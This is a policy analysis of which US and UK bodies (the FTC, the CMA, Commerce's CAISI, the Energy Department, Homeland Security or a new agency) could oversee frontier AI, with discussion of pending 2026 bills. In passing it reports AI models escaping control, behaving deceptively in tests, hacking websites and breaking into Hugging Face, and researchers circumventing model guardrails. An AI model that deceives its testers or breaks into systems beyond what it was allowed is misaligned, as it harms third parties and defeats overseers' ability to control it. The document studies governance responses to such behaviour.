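The last case matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A developer might use its most capable model only for its own research, so there would be no customers to deceive and no advertisements to check. The model could still escape the company's control, or a spy could steal it.

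### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To establish deception under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something likely to mislead consumers, that consumers acting reasonably would have been misled, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

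The FTC's 2020 case against the video-calling company Zoom shows how this works for a safety promise. The FTC alleged that Zoom had for years advertised end-to-end encryption, which should have kept even Zoom from seeing its users' meetings, while holding keys that could have given it access. The FTC did not need to show that anyone had listened in.

Suppose an AI developer's website says that the company tests every model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, and the company then skips the test to beat a rival to market. The FTC could compare the promise with the company's records. The company might reply that the promise was not material, since customers who want help with emails don't choose a chatbot for its biosecurity tests. That defense would be stronger if the promise appeared only in a technical document that few customers read.

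A consumer protection authority would find it harder to act against a company that promises little, because there is no false statement to challenge. Strict enforcement could therefore lead developers to replace specific commitments with phrases such as "we take safety seriously". California's SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and banning false statements about catastrophic risk.

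The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promise. Under a 1994 amendment, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2023 the FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified shoppers as thieves. The victims don't have to be the company's customers. In 2021 the FTC acted against SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring other people's phones. The FTC could try a similar argument on behalf of people whose websites an AI model had attacked.

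The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. In a 2016 case about LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, the FTC argued that a practice could be unfair if the possible harm was large, even if it was unlikely. A federal appeals court doubted this when it suspended the FTC's order later that year. In 2018 the court struck down the order on different grounds, finding its requirement of "reasonable" security too vague to enforce.

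Both objections could apply to frontier AI. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 10 deaths. Any safety regulator would take that seriously, but few people would call the attack likely. An order to make the model "reasonably safe" might also be too vague to enforce unless someone had already written detailed safety standards.

The FTC's penalties also come late. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, so it negotiates an order and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order from 2012. The FTC can ask a court to stop a practice sooner, but it has to persuade a judge that the practice probably broke the law.

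### The FTC's 2026 investigation

In April 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told a Senate committee that the agency should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026). He preferred to use existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and AI-assisted fraud (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The agency was already doing something close to this. In September 2025, for example, it asked seven companies how their chatbots affected children and teenagers (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*).

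Within months the FTC was investigating some of the most serious known failures of frontier AI. On 30 September an official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The investigation began before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The news came a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

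On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A deception case requires roughly these documents, since the marketing shows what the companies promised and the others show what they did. But several of the incidents involved unreleased models that had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the investigation may show whether consumer law applies to a model before its release.

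OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, while early reports carried no statement from Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic had warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By early December the FTC had announced no charges.

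The FTC's earlier investigation of OpenAI is a reason not to expect a quick result. It began in July 2023 and covered false statements generated by ChatGPT and the leak that Italy's data protection authority also investigated. More than two years later, the FTC had announced no outcome.

The FTC changed focus quickly, which counts against a strict theory of mission filtering, though politics may explain the change better than anything inside the agency. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report and fix rogue behavior immediately. The president had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so few people inside the agency could resist.

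The FTC's other main AI project of the summer followed a presidential order. In July, FTC (2026) proposed a policy under which a company that secretly steers its model toward ideological goals may be deceiving its users. The agency also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that most of the agency's earlier AI work concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do.

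Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the policy as covering undisclosed objectives in general, with ideology as one example. The policy might therefore help against a company that hid a dangerous goal in its model, but it could also cause trouble for one that quietly made its model worse at virology to hinder attackers. Consumer protection law generally favors disclosure, which can be unwise when someone planning an attack could read what is disclosed.

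### What the British authority looked for

The CMA reviewed foundation models in September 2023 and published an update in April 2024. When it announced the work, it acknowledged that AI raised questions of safety, security, copyright, privacy and human rights, but said the government and other regulators were considering many of these. It concentrated on whether developers could get the data, computing power, expertise and money they needed. It also looked at consumer harms such as false information, fake reviews and fraud.

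The update identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA worried that companies controlling essential inputs would withhold them from rivals, that companies with popular products would steer customers toward their own AI, and that partnerships would strengthen both.

It also wanted the market to keep a mix of closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. Open models help competition because small companies can build on them without asking permission. But as with DeepSeek's model, developers can't monitor downloaded copies, so an overseer concerned with catastrophes might want to restrict the most capable open models.

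The CMA then examined individual deals. In September 2024 it decided it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic under merger law, partly because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million. Sales are a sensible test of whether a deal matters to British customers, but they do not measure how dangerous a company's models are. A company with few British customers could build a model capable of shutting down British hospitals.

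The CMA had no duty to prevent catastrophes, so it wasn't negligent in leaving safety out of its reviews. But the reviews show what its staff knew how to investigate and how much any new mandate would have to add.

### When safety cooperation looks like collusion

Frontier developers might make everyone safer by sharing what they learn about dangerous models or by slowing down together. But competition authorities consider an agreement among rivals to produce less to be among the most serious offenses.

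*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) is the fullest recent legal analysis of a slowdown. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn some agreements, including deals to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

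The legal risk depends largely on how the companies design the pause. If each company decides for itself to stop work after its model fails a danger test, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A signed agreement to pause carries the most risk. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, who would test their models and order pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still hold back another company's product. The notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help prove an illegal agreement.

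Even a court willing to hear a justification might not accept safety as one. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to a closely monitored AI pause, because most of the people at risk are not parties to any transaction. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

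On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough.

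Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that others in the administration shared this view. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

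The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause would save the leading companies a great deal of money and, depending on its terms, could protect their lead over smaller rivals. That is an argument for strict conditions, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

There is little official guidance on cooperation between competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations as examples of subjects that might need guidance. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law could accommodate an agreed slowdown.

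The uncertainty also affects much milder cooperation. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In comments to the two agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share. They still shared some information, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, so the law seems to have limited safety cooperation without preventing it.

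Guidance could partly address AI developers' concern that sharing safety information might break competition law. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break that law, and they could say something similar about test methods and incident reports. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has gone further on climate change. Its 2023 guidance lets competitors cooperate against climate change if the benefits to all British consumers outweigh the harm to competition, and it offers them informal advice beforehand. So a competition authority can take account of a public good that its usual tests leave out.

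A pause is harder to protect. A waiver from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or cases by the states. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough either. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that officials had known of and approved their scheme to buy up surplus gasoline. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross defined danger thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Somebody would then have to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. If Congress gave that job to the FTC, the agency would have to order the kind of restraint that its competition lawyers are trained to prosecute.

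### The case for using them anyway

These authorities can act now. The FTC, for example, could demand internal records from two of the leading developers even without a federal statute on frontier AI. Its general powers also still apply when developers change their methods, whereas a threshold based on computing power might become obsolete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has similar powers, but only over financial products.

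An authority's experience in other industries is also useful. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, a maker of AI-based weapons scanners for schools, of exaggerating what its machines could detect. Investigators who have compared advertisements with test results for many kinds of product could also compare a developer's safety framework with its test results. They would still need scientists to judge whether the tests were any good.

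Such an authority also depends less on the industry. The law professor Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency regulating a single industry is easier for that industry to capture. An AI agency would regularly meet the same few companies, and many of its staff could expect to work for them later. FTC lawyers also handle cases in other industries and have other possible employers. This breadth protects the FTC from AI companies more than from politicians, and its few AI specialists might still leave for AI companies.

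This makes a good case for having a competition or consumer protection authority punish breaches, especially false statements about safety. The case for having it set safety standards or run dangerous-capability tests is much weaker.

State attorneys general already do similar work in the United States. They enforce their states' consumer protection laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation, and they can bring competition cases without federal permission. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

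A year earlier, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had obtained safety terms more relevant to catastrophes, when OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure its business. Under the terms announced in October 2025, a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general did not need a consumer to show an injury first, but they had this leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI and they supervise charities. They could not demand the same from an ordinary company.

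## Would commerce, security or energy departments suit the job?

Consumer protection lawyers can check whether a developer told the truth about its safety tests, but they can't run the tests themselves. The federal government's main testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the Commerce Department. Members of Congress have also proposed the Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the Department of Homeland Security. These departments have scientists, access to classified information and, in Commerce's case, the power to stop an export at short notice. The president can dismiss their heads at any time.

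### What CAISI does

The Biden administration created CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It put the institute inside NIST, which Congress founded in 1901 to maintain standard weights and measures and which has almost no regulatory power. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

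CAISI's staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, mainly in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Developers give them access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before a model's release and with some safeguards switched off. The staff try to get the model to do something harmful, such as finding a usable flaw in software, and tell the developer what they learned. They also test foreign models and, in theory, coordinate other agencies' work on AI risks. But according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, no statute gives CAISI these tasks, and no developer or official has to act on its results.

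CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Britain's AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Even so, CAISI has attracted well-regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

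The administration has repeatedly weakened CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a description of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By late July both Christiano and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had left.

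The developers' safety reports on three major models released in 2026 credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with any. The reports may understate CAISI's work, since some findings about weapons would be secret, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

### Economic growth and honest measurement

The Commerce Department says its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the Energy, War or State Department because that mission could conflict with safety.

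Since 2025 Commerce has run a program to sell packages of American AI technology abroad. If it also regulated frontier AI, it would have to support and restrain the same companies, the conflict that Carrigan linked to poor results. It would also have a reason to prefer test results that favor American models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. One finding was that attackers could hijack them much more easily than American ones. That was a real safety finding, but Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominated.

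However, Commerce's bureaus have very different missions. One promotes exports, another blocks exports that could threaten national security, and NIST works on measurement. The department's growth mission affects CAISI mainly through the secretary, who can decide which bureau's mission takes priority.

NIST's way of working suits testing better than the Commerce Department's slogan suggests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NIST investigated why the World Trade Center towers had collapsed. It had no power to require changes to buildings, but some of its recommendations later entered the model codes that American cities adopt. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. CAISI's staff, methods and agreements are already at NIST, so moving it could mean losing months of work and some of the staff.

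NIST has a reputation for neutrality, but a standards body can serve another agency's mission without knowing it. In 2006, NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately built in a weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

Congress has separated investigation from regulation before. It created the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation, then made it independent in 1975 so that it could criticize the department freely. The board can demand evidence but can't issue safety rules. CAISI's lack of legal power to see models is a bigger handicap than its location in Commerce. It could similarly be given the power to demand access, but not to punish, whether it stays in Commerce or leaves.

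### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked little of developers. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the order told the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China.

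Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department required licenses to export the models because researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first use of export controls directly on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule to control some weights, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

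The legal tool was an "is-informed letter". US export law lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the letter. The bureau doesn't have to propose a rule, take public comments or publish its reasons, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review. In 2022 the bureau used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China.

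An export license requirement can affect American customers too, because under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A company with users and engineers from many countries would struggle to obey such a rule and keep a model online, which probably explains why Anthropic withdrew both models completely.

The decision was formally Commerce's, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; the former White House AI adviser David Sacks; and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence. CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but CAISI's findings seem to have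 made little difference. Wiles and Bessent pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and the models returned on 1 July.

This account relies partly on anonymous sources and on reporting by Politico, so it is uncertain who persuaded whom. Still, political control explains the episode much better than mission filtering does. If Commerce had interpreted its powers to serve economic growth, it should have been reluctant to take two leading American products off the market and eager to bring them back. Instead it withdrew them within days, and officials from outside the department pushed for their return.

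The choice of tool shows a trace of mission filtering. The Bureau of Industry and Security exists to keep dangerous goods from foreign adversaries, and requiring an export license treats an AI model as that kind of problem. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, the letter would have done nothing about an American who used the same tricks to get around the guardrails, or about a model that escaped its developer's control. But export law was also the only strong power the department had, so the choice is weak evidence of how its staff think.

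The episode's main advantage was speed. A government with no AI statute stopped the distribution of two models it considered dangerous, faster than a court or a new agency probably could have. The disadvantage was that other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in October an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

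Moving CAISI to another department would not have prevented any of this. The president could put the same pressure on a secretary of energy.

### Energy, Homeland Security and the NSA

The table shows the main proposals for a federal home. None of them had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Home | Main powers | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Test frontier models and keep untested ones off the market | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
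| Great American AI Act | CAISI, outside NIST but still in Commerce | License private auditors | Discussion draft of June 2026, later split into narrower bills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Test and advise | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| Shutdown bill | Homeland Security | Shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled in the House in July |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary in Commerce | License private auditors; suspend models in an emergency | Introduced in July; revised summary in November |
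| Senate negotiators' proposal | Commerce Secretary | Demand proof of reasonable precautions | Talks stalled in late September |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing a frontier model. Developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to begin standardized tests, some of them classified. The tests would cover loss of control, "scheming behavior", use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious erosion of civil liberties and of competition.

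The Energy Department has a good claim to part of this work. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. US law treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, so an AI company can't easily write its own test of whether a model could reveal dangerous details. Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency since 2024 to test its models and build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

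The Energy Department has much less to do with the other items on the list. If it interpreted the mandate in terms of its old mission, it would probably produce excellent tests for nuclear risks, reasonable ones for attacks on the power grid, and little on civil liberties.

The Department of Energy also has a conflict of interest, because it gives AI companies access to supercomputers and wants their models for its scientists. The department inherited the research side of the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1988 Congress set up a separate board to monitor safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. Giving the department the power to approve AI models would partly recreate the commission's combination of promotion and regulation, which Congress ended in 1974.

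The shutdown bill followed the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. It would give this power to Homeland Security, which already contains CISA. CISA helps companies and agencies defend their computers and responds to attacks at all hours.

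Homeland Security was founded to prevent terrorism. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital fits that mission well, but a model that breaks into a company with no human attacker fits it less well. The department would also need someone to tell it when to use the power. CISA, its cybersecurity agency, has a discouraging recent record on gathering reports. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, and it missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rules.

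The NSA, to which the June order gave a role, has more technical talent than either department, but its two missions, protecting American government systems and breaking into foreign ones, conflict. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use the flaw for spying. After hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A model that finds such flaws is useful to the NSA even though it endangers the public. The agency could give CAISI's testers secret information about threats without deciding which models the public may use.

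### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal began as part of a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it on 2 June 2026. Part of its first title would have moved CAISI out of NIST, put the center in charge of licensing private auditors, and authorized $100 million a year. CAISI could also have paid technical experts above the normal government scale. But most Democrats thought the draft overrode too many state laws, and the sponsors began to pursue its parts separately.

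One part became the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A House budget rule kept the committee from authorizing more than $20 million. The text, published by the House Science Committee (2026), gives the Commerce Secretary three months to appoint a qualified director. It also orders a study for Congress on whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers and money. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore it.

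The other part, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It does not mention CAISI. A single line in its definitions creates the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would do almost all the work. The July text includes no section establishing an office, no dedicated funding and no special power to hire experts. The Commerce Secretary alone would choose this under secretary, whereas the president appoints Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

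The new Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules by the bill's 180-day deadline, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and register developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An official who started without staff would probably have to borrow people from CAISI or miss the deadline. Britain's Building Safety Regulator moved slowly when it depended on borrowed experts.

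If the Secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

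These safeguards clearly improve on an export control letter. But the bill would make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a secretary of commerce refused to act, no other department could act on those grounds. The Federal Reserve had a similar monopoly over broad mortgage rules before 2008.

The bill's standard of safety leaves even more room for Commerce's old mission. Licensed auditors would assess whether a developer had done enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model should bring benefits worth B = $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cause losses of L = $5 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of catastrophe, p, satisfies:

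p < B / L = 20 / 5,000 = 0.4%

The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion, but fails if it is 1 in 100, which gives an expected loss of $50 billion. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, whereas sales forecasts are easy to obtain. A department that measures its success by growth could therefore legally approve auditing methods that favor release. A standard that capped the probability of catastrophe would leave benefits out of the calculation, but the probability would be just as hard to estimate.

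The bill also ties its duties to a company's size. Under the House of Representatives text, only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would need a licensed auditor. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore train a highly dangerous model without one, although an emergency order could still apply.

In a document about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended the sponsors' choice of private auditors, arguing that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and could use the same technology as the developers. It also said that letting state attorneys general enforce the law would keep the federal government from being a single point of failure. The second argument is stronger, but under the July bill the states could enforce only the audit and reporting duties. They could not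 issue emergency orders, and the bill would stop them from adding their own safety duties in the areas it covers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Kelley's (2026) *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in and pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill.

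On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to her news release (Targeted News Service). The revision provides for an Office of AI Security, which answers the complaint that the July bill created an official but no office. An office established by statute is also harder for a later secretary to dissolve quietly. It could still end up as weak as CAISI if Congress doesn't fund it or the Secretary ignores it.

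### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar led negotiations on a separate bill. They started with developers' responsibilities rather than a new office. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators considered making companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for the federal courts. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

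This kind of duty adapts easily to new dangers because Congress doesn't have to list the precautions in advance. But Commerce would need its own experts to judge the proof, and a court might find "reasonable" too vague to enforce, as one did in the LabMD case.

Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. A central question in the wider debate was who should test the models. Government testers can use secret information and don't depend on developers for their income, but CAISI's experience shows how easily a White House can silence them. Private auditors are harder for politicians to control, but the companies they examine usually pay them.

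On 16 September, a group of organizations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government and compulsory audits by independent evaluators. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they also asked Congress to let states go further. In December, the leading bills still differed on who should do the testing.

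The larger obstacle was the president. Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later Thune said the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). But by 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

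The House had not settled on one approach either. On the day Trahan published her revision, three other representatives announced their own plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but would have to take it through the committees again.

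## What would a new specialized agency gain, and what would it cost?

A specialized agency would work only on AI, whereas Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security would each have to fit AI oversight around their older work. The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the industry, also asked for an AI agency. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed one.

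Montgomery set out the company's case in The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*. She argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology, because the harm occurs where people come into contact with it. The agency that regulates cars would handle self-driving software, and the one that regulates railroads would handle AI on trains. A center of expertise elsewhere in government would advise them but not regulate. Google likewise told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" approach to a "Department of AI". Under the hub-and-spoke approach, a body such as NIST would inform the regulators of each sector.

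This approach suits trains and cars. It does little when a model breaks into another company's computers from inside its developer's laboratory, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, because no sector regulator supervises the laboratory.

Members of Congress first proposed a new agency, then turned to existing departments. Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill for an agency to oversee AI and digital platforms soon after Altman's testimony, according to TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, proposed an independent licensing body that September, but their 2025 bill gave the job to the Energy Department. Anthropic has since proposed a bill that would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The leading frontier AI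 bills of December 2026 also assigned oversight to Commerce.

### Three plans from 2026

The law professor Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations for President Obama, wants an AI Regulatory Commission. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) offers 16 tentative notes on its design. He thinks the commission should be able to investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules and impose civil penalties, and should have explicit power to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license AI companies and whether they should fund it. He would prefer an independent commission, but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow one.

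Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stronger body. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban AI that outperforms people at most tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to it before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

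Senate Democrats proposed a smaller body, an AI Safety Board, which an earlier text from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill's failure is therefore little evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

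| | AI Regulatory Commission | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Warner's board (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Preferably five members | A cabinet department, with a scientific advisory board | A board |
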